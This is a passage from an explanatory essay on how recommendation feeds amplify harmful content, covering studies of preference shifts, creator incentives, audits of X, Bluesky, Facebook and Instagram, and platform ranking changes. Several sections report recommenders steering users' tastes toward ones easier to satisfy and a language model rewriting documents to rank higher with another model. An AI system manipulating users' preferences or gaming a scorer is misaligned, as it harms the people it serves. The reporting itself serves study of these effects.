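| Re-estimates tastes and re-ranks | 74.2% | 5.5% | −4.8 |
| Recommends at random | 38.5% | 12.9% | −12.5 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 77% compares the first row with the last. The improvement over the policy that assumes fixed tastes was 37% for science fiction and between 17% and 31% for the other four genres. Re-ranking did nearly as well as modelling the drift for fantasy films, so the worst case in the proof does not always occur.

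The theorem depends on the assumption that the platform never recommends harmful items. If a feed can show them, a harm penalty is useful even when tastes are fixed, because it can rank those items lower. The theorem is therefore not an argument against X's negative weights for reports and mutes. The model also assumes that users who ignore the recommendations always consume something else instead of putting the phone down, which makes keeping people on the feed look safer than it may be.

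### Forecasting a change in tastes

Chee and colleagues' method knew exactly how tastes would drift. A real platform would have to estimate this, ideally before launching a new feed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do so:

1. Train a network on records of what people saw and chose, so that it outputs a belief about each person's current tastes.
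2. Simulate what the new recommender would show, what the person would choose, and how their tastes would move, one step at a time.
3. Score the choices by the person's tastes at that moment, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.
4. Train the recommender to maximise the sum of the three scores.

In a simulation, a recommender that planned for long-run engagement scored 7.49 by users' tastes at the time, but −0.08 by their original tastes and −1.09 by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. It had shifted users' tastes toward ones that were easier to satisfy. Training on all three scores lowered the first to 5.28 but raised the others to 6.21 and 4.57. The researchers had designed the simulated users so that steering them would increase engagement. The simulation therefore shows that this training can work, but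 not how much real feeds steer people.

Those figures come from a recommender trained with access to the true dynamics. When the researchers used dynamics learned from records instead, the recommenders ranked in the same order, but the forecasts overestimated the worst one, which had no penalty. Its forecast total was 7.17, while its true total was 3.36. For the recommender with the penalty, the forecast was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52.

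The method needs records from many different rankings, because a new feed produces histories that the old one never did. It also needs a rule that links tastes to choices, an assumption of the kind PEAR relied on. In the simulation, a wrong rule made the network worse at predicting choices, which gives staff at least one warning sign to watch for.

A change in recorded behaviour can also look like a change in tastes when tastes have stayed the same. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyses a field experiment in which a short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo's explanation is that the campaign made the recommender show content it would rarely have chosen, people turned out to like it,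 and the recommender kept recommending it.

A platform could separate the two explanations by showing randomly chosen videos in a few slots, before and after such a campaign, to both the people who received it and a comparison group. If the campaign group's choices in those slots changed more than the comparison group's, its tastes probably changed. If only the rest of the feed changed, the change came from what the ranking had learned.

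### Which version of a person counts?

Even a perfect forecast of how a feed will change people's tastes does not determine which changes are bad. One standard is people's original tastes, but it would treat learning to love opera as harm. Another is the tastes people would develop from random recommendations, but those recommendations influence people too, and a year of watching them may not lead to better tastes than a good feed would. The 2022 paper presents both standards as rough approximations that will penalise some harmless changes.

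Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how much depends on the choice. Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos. The first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth +100. By the third video, the total is positive. The best policy depends on whose preferences the system counts:

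| Preferences that count | If Bob starts as a sceptic | If Bob starts as a believer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's at each moment | Show the videos | Show the videos |
| Bob's at the start | Don't show them | Show the videos |
| Bob's at the end | Show the videos | Show the videos |
| Those of every version of Bob | Don't show them | Don't show them |

Recommenders that plan for long-run engagement come closest to the first row. The rule in the last row allows influence only if every version of Bob would prefer it to having no system at all, which often leaves the system with no permitted action. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

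More certainty about Bob doesn't help, because the system in the example already has accurate information about what both versions of him want. The numbers alone also aren't enough to decide whether to show him the videos. If the videos were a maths course that Bob dreaded at first and then loved, the same numbers would seem to be a reason to show them.

Planning only one step ahead removes the incentive for influence that benefits the system later, such as turning Bob into a believer. But it also leads the system to show more clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and reduces people's trust in the platform later. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

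### Creators learn what travels

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the HKS Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking also influences the people who post. As they learn which messages get rewarded, the supply of information changes for everyone. A feed could therefore do serious damage even where experiments find little short-term effect on viewers' attitudes.

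The amplification ratio can stay the same when this happens. In the earlier example, hostile posts made up 3% of everything published and 12% of the ranked feed, for a ratio of 4. If creators respond to the ranking by posting more hostile content, and the shares rise to 6% and 24%, people see twice as many hostile posts but the ratio is still 4.

There is good evidence that hostility is rewarded with more engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) analyzes 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news media and politicians, and finds that posts about the opposing political side were consistently more likely to be shared than posts about the poster's own side. Language about opponents was associated with an increase in shares 4.8 times as large as the increase associated with negative language in general.

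People also respond to such rewards, though the changes are small. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. When likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day, after adjusting for how much they tweeted and how much feedback their other tweets got. The effect was weaker for people who had been tweeting longer, so it would be wrong to compound it daily. In two experiments with 240 people in total, positive feedback also increased outrage. The study measured likes and shares, not ranking, but a post shown to more people has more chances to collect both.

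Competition for engagement can lead creators to post material that leaves viewers with no benefit. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can raise engagement through quality or through easier tricks that annoy viewers. Suppose an effortless post is worth 1 to a viewer, each unit of quality adds 1, each unit of tricks subtracts 1, and viewers leave if the total falls below zero. If tricks take no effort, a creator with 3 units of quality will add 4 units of tricks, so the post is worth nothing to the viewer. Better posts can include more tricks before viewers leave, and the paper finds that quality and tricks tend to occur together in Twitter data. With random recommendations, creators gain nothing from either, so they post effortless material worth 1 to each viewer. These posts are low quality, but viewers are still better off than under the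 engagement ranking.

Creators need a reason to make good posts, so ignoring engagement is not enough. In the model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), quality collapses if the feed matches posts to people's interests and disregards quality. Requiring a minimum quality for exposure partly solves the problem, but the most able creators do just enough to meet it and the least able give up. A filter for harmful content could similarly lead creators to settle just inside the limit.

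The link between score and quality can weaken even if the ranking method never changes. In *CHASE* (2026), one language model repeatedly rewrote documents to rank higher with a second model, while a third rated their quality. Across six subject areas, the features that the ranking rewarded became less aligned with rated quality, although the pattern differed a lot between areas. Arbitrary rewriting did not explain the results. Human creators are slower and have other motives, so the simulation is weak evidence of how fast this would happen on a real feed.

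### What doubt could cover

A recommender could treat the strength of drift as also uncertain, and avoid long runs of similar items when it can't predict their effect on a person. Learning that strength would take months of varied recommendations to similar people. To account for the harm in Chee and colleagues' model, the recommender would also need surveys or volunteer panels that record what people look at elsewhere, because the feed's own records don't cover that. Someone would still have to make a value judgment about which version of Bob should count, although a platform can ask people beforehand how they would like their tastes to develop.

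A platform can partly account for creators' adaptation by becoming less certain as its evidence ages. In the previous section's example, ten survey answers put the engagement bias of angry posts at 0.875, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Suppose the platform assumes that this bias changes by a random amount each month, with a standard deviation of 0.2. After a year without surveys, the standard deviation of its estimate would grow to 0.75. Ten new answers would then get 85% of the weight in the revised estimate, compared with 45% if the platform had assumed a stable bias.

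But creators don't change their posts at random. If they learn to add 0.1 to the bias every month, it rises from 1 to 2.2 over the year, while the platform's estimate stays at 0.875 until someone runs another survey. The wider uncertainty makes the error less surprising, at just under two standard deviations instead of more than four, but doesn't reduce it.

Ordinary experiments provide little data on how creators respond to a new ranking. If 1% of viewers get a feed that halves the reach of angry posts, the people who write those posts lose only 0.5% of their audience and have no reason to change. After a full launch, they would lose half. To measure their response, a platform could change the ranking for whole countries or language communities and wait several months. If it kept the old ranking for a small group of viewers in each place, it could also see how much of the change in people's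 feeds came from the posts themselves rather than the ranking. If angry posts fell in that group's feeds, compared with feeds in places where nothing had changed, that would suggest creators had started to post something else.

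## What do audits and field experiments show about where the harm comes from?

If a feed amplifies harmful posts because its predictions are overconfident, the harm should be concentrated where data are sparse and should shrink as predictions improve. A feed that optimises the wrong objective should still cause harm where data are plentiful, and better predictions could increase that harm.

Suppose a feed fills a slot with whichever of two posts has engaged the larger share of its past viewers. One is the cooking video from earlier, which engages 30% of viewers, and the other is a harmful post. If the harmful post really engages only 20%, it can win only by luck. If it engages 40%, like the angry post, it should win. Its chance of getting the slot depends on how many people have already seen each post:

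| Past showings of each post | Harmful post engages 20% | Harmful post engages 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30% | 68% |
| 100 | 5% | 93% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

After 1,000 showings, the feed almost always identifies the more engaging post. It therefore excludes the harmful post if that post engages 20% of viewers and includes it if it engages 40%.

A platform could run this test by giving two groups of users the same weights but different prediction models, one current and one retired a year ago. If the group with the better model saw more hostile posts, the objective would be the likely cause. None of the studies below did this, and none varied how a feed handles uncertainty. Outside researchers can record what a feed shows and reorder it with a browser extension, but they can't see how sure the platform was of each prediction, so their evidence bears on the test only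 indirectly.

The test also covers only uncertainty about engagement. A feed that accounted for uncertainty about how much a reply is worth might demote the angry post even after a million showings, so evidence that harm persists in content with well-measured engagement doesn't count against that approach.

### Political tweets that readers didn't want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set was the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed, and the other was the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The differences below are in standard deviations of the chronological ratings:

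| Rating | Ranked feed compared with newest first |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

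The last two rows matter most for the test. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so its predictions of engagement were good enough to change behaviour. But the ranked feed was barely better than the chronological feed at finding tweets people wanted, and it was worse at finding political tweets they wanted. Purely random errors would have brought in unwanted tweets of every kind, and there is no obvious reason they would have brought in angry ones more often.

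Overconfidence could still produce this pattern if Twitter's predictions were noisier for angry tweets than for others. A larger share of angry tweets would then get scores that were far too high, and these would rise to the top through the optimizer's curse. Milli and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the predictions.

They also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each of about twenty they were shown, and simulated a feed of the ten rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the one Twitter's ranking produced, and readers felt happier.

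But ranking by stated preference may also make a feed more one-sided. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Participants' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between this ranking and the engagement ranking. A variant that used hostility to break ties reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side.

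The simulation changed the objective and also removed prediction error, because Twitter had to predict how people would react, while the simulated feed used their actual answers. Isolating the objective's effect would require ranking the same tweets by what each person really liked and replied to. If that feed contained as much anger as Twitter's, prediction error could not be the reason for it.

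The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The simulated feed also had very few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had already selected about half of them. A platform with thousands of candidate tweets might find civil posts from opponents that people would be glad to read.

### Declared values and amplified values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) judged the feed by the values that people say guide their lives, rather than by satisfaction with single tweets. This is the study of 715 X users mentioned at the start, conducted in September and October 2024.

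Participants rated 19 values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed, and the researchers estimated which values made such a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with several other rankings. The correlations run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

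| Compared with users' declared values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values in posts by followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the feed amplifies | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that share their values, and they mostly like and repost posts that do too. But X's feed favours posts that express different values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because people often reply to argue, and X gives replies a high weight. A Democrat who argues with posts about tradition would then see more of those posts and have more chances to argue. Every prediction in this loop could be correct, so the fault would lie in the weight the feed gives replies.

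The evidence on replies is slight, since only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 engagements recorded from 149 people were replies. Epstein and colleagues say future work must test the mechanism causally. In a replication, the correlation for amplified values was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

A mismatch in values also isn't necessarily harmful. The feed gave the largest boost to posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition, and it demoted posts that expressed caring. Someone who ranks security low could still benefit from reading about a burglary in their street.

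According to Stanford HAI's article on the study, the feed drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. The objective explanation predicts this, but Epstein and colleagues didn't measure it, because they never compared a better predictor with a worse one.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment that let people set sliders for the same 19 values and reordered their feeds to match. The average Kendall correlation between this order and the engagement order was 0.06, which means the two agreed on about 53% of pairs of posts, compared with 50% by chance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so ranking by engagement matched some people's value-based order fairly well but partly reversed it for others.

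A correlation this close to zero is easier to explain if engagement ranking predicts the wrong target reasonably accurately. If it were predicting the right target with noise, the noise would have to be enormous to produce this result.

### Do feeds promote posts they know little about?

The overconfidence explanation implies that harmful posts get through because the feed has too little data on reactions to them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports relevant data from an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants also ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts under each setting.

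The median post in X's ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. A quarter of posts had four likes or fewer in the chronological feed, and 174 or fewer in the ranked feed. The ranked feed also showed 27% more posts by political activists than the chronological feed, 22% more by entertainment accounts and 58% fewer by news organisations. X was therefore promoting activists in a feed made up mostly of popular posts, for which it had plenty of data.

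This counts against overconfidence, with some reservations. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the likes after X had ranked the posts, and some of those posts may have been obscure when X first promoted them. X can also have extensive data about a post and still be unsure how a particular user will react to it. And Gauthier and colleagues don't break the results down by popularity, so we can't tell whether activists gained most among well-known posts or obscure ones.

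An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users, avoids the timing problem because the researchers wrote the ranking code themselves. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a team led by William Brady randomly assigned each of 2,000 American users one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Brady had submitted the plan to *Nature* as a Registered Report, so referees reviewed the design before the team ran the experiment.

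The engagement feed started with the posts that had attracted the most engagement on Bluesky over the previous day and week, then picked those most similar to posts the user had engaged with before. Posts with little engagement therefore had little chance of appearing. Even so, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), people on this feed saw about 37% more moral outrage and political content than people on a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

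Among the studies here, this is the clearest evidence that a feed can amplify such content without relying on posts with little engagement data. The pilot used no predictions at all, so overconfidence could not have affected its ranking. It took the 250 posts with the most recorded likes from one week in May 2024. A classifier rated 4.3% of them as toxic, compared with 2.9% of all posts, an amplification of about 1.5. But that is only about 11 toxic posts where 7 would be expected, and chance alone would produce 11 or more about one time in nine. The main experiment drew on roughly 20 million posts, so its results are much firmer.

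The third feed also favoured engaging posts, but it promoted constructive posts and penalised toxic political posts and accounts that posted more than five times a day. People on it saw less toxic and outraged content than people on the engagement feed. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more. In this experiment, changing the objective therefore reduced the amplification without any estimate of uncertainty.

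Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement feed was much simpler than X's. More political content during an election isn't necessarily harmful, so the moral outrage figure is more relevant than the politics figure.

### Does hostility bring engagement?

For the recommender's objective to be the source of the harm, harmful posts must also attract more engagement than their value to users would justify. Browser-extension experiments have tested this by removing hostile posts and recording what people do.

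Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements. For six weeks, they hid posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of these people if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten readers would find the text toxic. This removed 7% of what that group would have seen in their browsers.

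People then used the platforms less. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9% drop, and saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media. Their own posts and comments also became 25% to 30% less toxic.

Toxic content raised engagement, so a model that predicts engagement more accurately should get better at finding toxic content. This is the strongest experimental support for the idea that better prediction could increase the harm.

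A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, which didn't use a feed algorithm, supports the same conclusion. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would need to read similar posts again. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but people wanted about the same for a merely profane post as for a neutral one. Some toxic content may therefore attract clicks while making people worse off, and some may just entertain them. In the abstract of their May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept the engagement result but dropped their earlier statement that engagement and welfare can diverge.

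The treated group couldn't react to toxic posts in their browsers for six weeks, but the platforms' algorithms didn't seem to respond by offering fewer. The posts sent to this group, before the extension hid any, were just as toxic as those sent to everyone else. One possible reason is that participants still saw toxic posts on their phones.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) got a weaker result on engagement in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as support for political violence or hatred of the other party, and flagged posts with at least four. About 11% of the posts people normally saw were flagged.

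Moving these posts down reduced exposure to them by 91%. Participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and their anger while scrolling fell by 5 points. Adding more of these posts to other people's feeds cooled their feelings by 2.5 points and raised their anger by 5 points. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

Neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. On these data, engagement ranking would promote political posts in general but would not favor the hostile ones. This counts against the simplest version of the objective explanation, in which hostile posts rise because each one gets more engagement than its civil equivalent.

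The conflict with the toxic-content experiment may be smaller than it looks. In the 2025 *Science* study, people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts instead of 5.0%, and people shown more liked 5.5% instead of 4.5%. Both differences are consistent with hostility raising engagement, and a week may have been too short to measure an effect of that size. The Decoder reported that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

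Demoting hostile posts also reduces anger regardless of why X displayed them. It would have worked just as well if X had overestimated the posts' appeal. These experiments show that the posts affect people and that a platform could display fewer of them, but not why X displayed them.

A larger experiment suggests that feeds do not maximise engagement perfectly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Some rankings promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, one added news from reliable sources, and another replaced political posts with ones that both parties should find valuable.

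Taken together, the five rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased time on X by 0.32. The increase shows that X's existing feed was not maximizing time on the site. Either X's predictions contain errors that reduce engagement, or its formula is designed to maximize something other than time. The second is plausible, since the code X released in August 2026 gives viewing time very little weight. But overconfidence could still be part of the explanation, because a feed that falls short of what it was designed to maximize may also be promoting some harmful posts by mistake.

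The alternative rankings reduced hostility between party supporters by only 0.027 standard deviations, and people reported slightly worse experiences overall. Their experiences worsened mostly because of the added news and a ranking that challenged political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant loss of satisfaction. None of the rankings had a detectable effect on well-being.

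### Null results and the amplification paradox

Other research leaves it unclear how much harm there is to explain. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their attitudes and level of polarisation didn't detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources on Facebook also found no effect on polarisation.

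These null results concern effects on people's beliefs, so they don't rule out amplification. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite the same chronological-feed experiment as evidence that ranking increases exposure to uncivil content. Unpleasant content may leave people worse off even if their politics stay the same.

Gauthier and colleagues' own experiment suggests another reason for caution. Switching people who had previously used X's chronological feed to the ranked feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed polarisation or well-being.

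The likely reason for the asymmetry is that people followed new accounts while using the ranked feed, and those accounts stayed in their chronological feeds. After the experiment moved participants to the ranked feed, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of participants who had never switched. If the same thing happened on Facebook, turning off the algorithm in 2020 came too late to undo its effects. But the study can't rule out another explanation, that people who choose a chronological feed differ in personality from those who don't.

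The study also can't establish why X favoured conservative posts. The ranked feed showed 20% more conservative posts but only 3% more liberal ones. This difference could reflect engagement, but Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects also depend on its owner's preferences. If X's management wanted this result, neither overconfidence nor a mistaken objective would explain it.

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) make the broader objection that the average person sees little problematic content, that algorithms don't explain most of what people do see, and that social media isn't one of the main causes of problems such as polarisation.

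Automated accounts that click through recommendations often arrive at extreme material, but most people who consume it arrive by other routes, such as links from other websites. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) call this conflict the **amplification paradox**. Using a simulation, they argue that it arises because real users rarely choose niche content they don't value, while an automated account follows whatever the system suggests.

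A program that clicks at random can be much more likely to open extreme videos than a person is. Suppose every list of ten recommendations includes one extreme video. The program has an 88% chance of opening at least one within 20 clicks. A person who picks the extreme video only once in 200 lists has a 10% chance in the same number of clicks. The recommender also learns from that person's choices, so it may start to show extreme videos less often.

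In this case, more data reduces amplification, as the overconfidence explanation predicts. People who don't value extreme videos also don't click on them, so engagement is a good proxy for what they value. In Milli and colleagues' audit, by contrast, the engagement ranking selected political tweets that people said they didn't want. Better prediction should therefore reduce the amplification of material that most people ignore, but may increase it for material that they dislike and still engage with.

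### New accounts on Instagram

Overconfidence should be easiest to find in new accounts, since the platform knows almost nothing about the user. In November 2026, a report by the Nexus Project, a watchdog group, examined how Instagram promotes antisemitic content. A journalist, Harrison Dupré (2026), then tested this independently with a new account. *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* describes searching for words such as "synagogue", "rabbi" and "Judaism", tapping on some of the results, and scrolling through a few accounts that shared antisemitic posts, without liking, sharing or following anything.

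Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. Later that day, Instagram also recommended videos that questioned whether Hitler was evil. Meta replied that creating an account specifically to engage with certain content doesn't represent genuine use, and that it was improving its detection of coded antisemitic language.

This looks like a failure caused by too little data. A few taps are weak evidence of what someone wants, and a cautious recommender would have kept the feed mixed for longer. But Instagram probably had plenty of data on some of the posts, since one of the creators had more than 500,000 followers. The first searches also returned hateful posts among the top results, before the account had much history. That suggests a failure of moderation or search, which neither explanation covers.

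Observing one account without a comparison can't separate these causes. Researchers could create many accounts that make the same searches, then have some tap on hateful posts, some on ordinary posts and some on nothing. If too little data were the problem, the feeds of accounts that stopped tapping on hateful posts should recover as Instagram collected more evidence. If the feeds stayed hateful after hundreds of skipped posts, a lack of data would be an unlikely explanation.

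Even a well-calibrated system might have filled Harrison Dupré's feed with the same material. Suppose one new user in 200 wants extremist posts, and such users are 20 times as likely as others to make these searches and taps. Bayes' rule gives a 9% chance that this user wants them and a 91% chance that the user is curious, alarmed or writing an article. If both kinds of user tap on 30% of extremist posts and 10% of ordinary ones, a feed that ranks by expected taps would put the extremist posts first, even though the system correctly estimates that the user probably doesn't want them.

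## What happened when platforms changed their objectives or their confidence thresholds?

Outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking formula or its filters' confidence thresholds, but platforms regularly change both. Platform documents, some published and some leaked, are the most direct evidence of how these changes affect harmful content, though they seldom include full methods or margins of error.

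### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that start conversations. Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would predict which posts people would want to discuss with friends and rank them higher. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, cited research finding that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall.

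Facebook staff measured success by a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) lists the point values, taken from leaked documents. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. These points were then multiplied according to how close the people were. One BuzzFeed post about white people got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising it or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the post earned between 545,000 and 870,000 points before multipliers, depending on how many shares included text.

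Facebook had some survey evidence for these weights. According to a CNN story carried by KEYT, it asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. But people can value comments in general and still dislike the ones a feed attracts by rewarding comments.

As Facebook expected, people spent less time on the platform. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Company researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. This is only the team's own estimate, but it fits the evidence that people post more of what gets rewarded.

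In spring 2020, Facebook removed "downstream MSI" from its ranking formula for civic and health information. This component had boosted posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. In early tests, reducing it helped limit false content, though Hagey and Horwitz give no figures. The change altered the objective, but it also dropped a prediction about people several steps away from the viewer. Such predictions are presumably noisy, so some of the benefit may have come from removing errors.

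Facebook's angry reaction is a clearer case because the company changed the weight of a single behaviour. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that emoji reactions once counted five times as much as likes. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. When the company finally cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, people saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity didn't change.

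Before that, Facebook had tried to demote suspect posts by halving their scores. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top. Facebook would have had to halve such a score 20 times to bring it below 1,000.

Facebook later reduced the reach of news and politics as a whole. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) finds that reactions to posts by 40 news organisations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to 21 other pages rose. Low-quality sources lost the most, but a cut this broad also hides useful reporting. Reactions to news rose again after Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended the policy in 2025.

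### Demoting what users call bad for the world

In 2020 Facebook tested an objective that could include harm to people other than the viewer. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to choose "bad" for posts that many people had seen.

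Facebook has the most engagement data on these widely seen posts, so the finding counts against the idea that harm comes mainly from too little data. People may also have called a post bad for the world because it reported bad news, and widely seen posts probably include a lot of news.

The team trained a model to predict these answers and demoted posts that the model predicted users would call bad. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". A second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable content in the feed than the first but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

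Facebook abandoned the first version because visits fell, not because it doubted the predictions, so better calibration would not have changed the decision. In effect, the company applied the rule of a conservative bandit, with visits as the reward and almost no loss allowed.

Fewer visits could mean that the demotion had removed something people valued, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people stop opening an app when they expect it to leave them worse off. But people also open apps out of habit, or to check on an argument. Facebook could have investigated this by asking both groups, some weeks later, whether they were glad of the time they had spent on the app.

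### Surveys as policy at YouTube and Meta

According to YouTube's own account, it added watch time to its recommendation system in 2012 because people were clicking on videos that turned out not to be what they wanted. Views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube later added "valued watchtime", which counts only videos that viewers rate four or five stars. A model predicts these ratings, and staff check it against survey answers held back from its training. YouTube doesn't say how much the surveys changed what people watched.

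YouTube says that satisfaction isn't enough, because someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and YouTube doesn't want to recommend it. Human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and a classifier extends their judgements to the whole site. YouTube began demoting such "borderline" videos in 2019. In the United States, the time people spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

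YouTube achieved this reduction, one of the largest any platform has reported, by adding a second target alongside satisfaction. The figure leaves out views that came through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites.

Meta trained a model on survey answers to predict whether Facebook Reels videos match a user's interests. The previous rule was a poor proxy for those interests. When it classed a video as a match, survey answers agreed only 48.3% of the time. Meta reports that the new model raised this to 63.2% and increased the share of matching videos it found from 45.4% to 66.1%. The feed uses the model's predictions to give some videos a modest boost and demote others.

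In the live test, high ratings rose by 5.4%, but violations of Meta's content rules fell by only 0.34%. This suggests that a feed can get better at matching people's interests while showing almost as much content that breaks the rules. The survey measures only how well videos match people's interests, and hateful videos can match them too.

### Does less harmful content mean less business?

The fall in visits to Facebook suggests a commercial obstacle, but other platforms have reduced unwanted content without a measurable loss. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. In the second, a classifier scored posts and comments for toxicity as people published them, and the feed hid anything scoring 0.70 or more from half of 100,000 users. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%,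 with no significant effect on how often people visited or how much they read and wrote.

Only about one in 1,700 of the posts viewed in the unfiltered group counted as offensive, so most users had little offensive content to miss. The same classifier chose which posts to hide and counted the offensive views, so the 95% figure doesn't show how many hidden posts were harmless.

| Change | Unwanted content | Use of the platform |
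| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook: no points for angry reactions | Less misinformation and graphic violence | No change in activity |
| Facebook: strong "bad for the world" demotion | Less objectionable content | Fewer visits |
| YouTube: demotion of tabloid-style videos | Amount not reported | Watch time up 0.5% |
| Meta: survey-trained Reels model | Rule violations down 0.34% | Engagement up 5.2% |
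| Nextdoor: hiding offensive posts | Views of them down 95% | No significant change |
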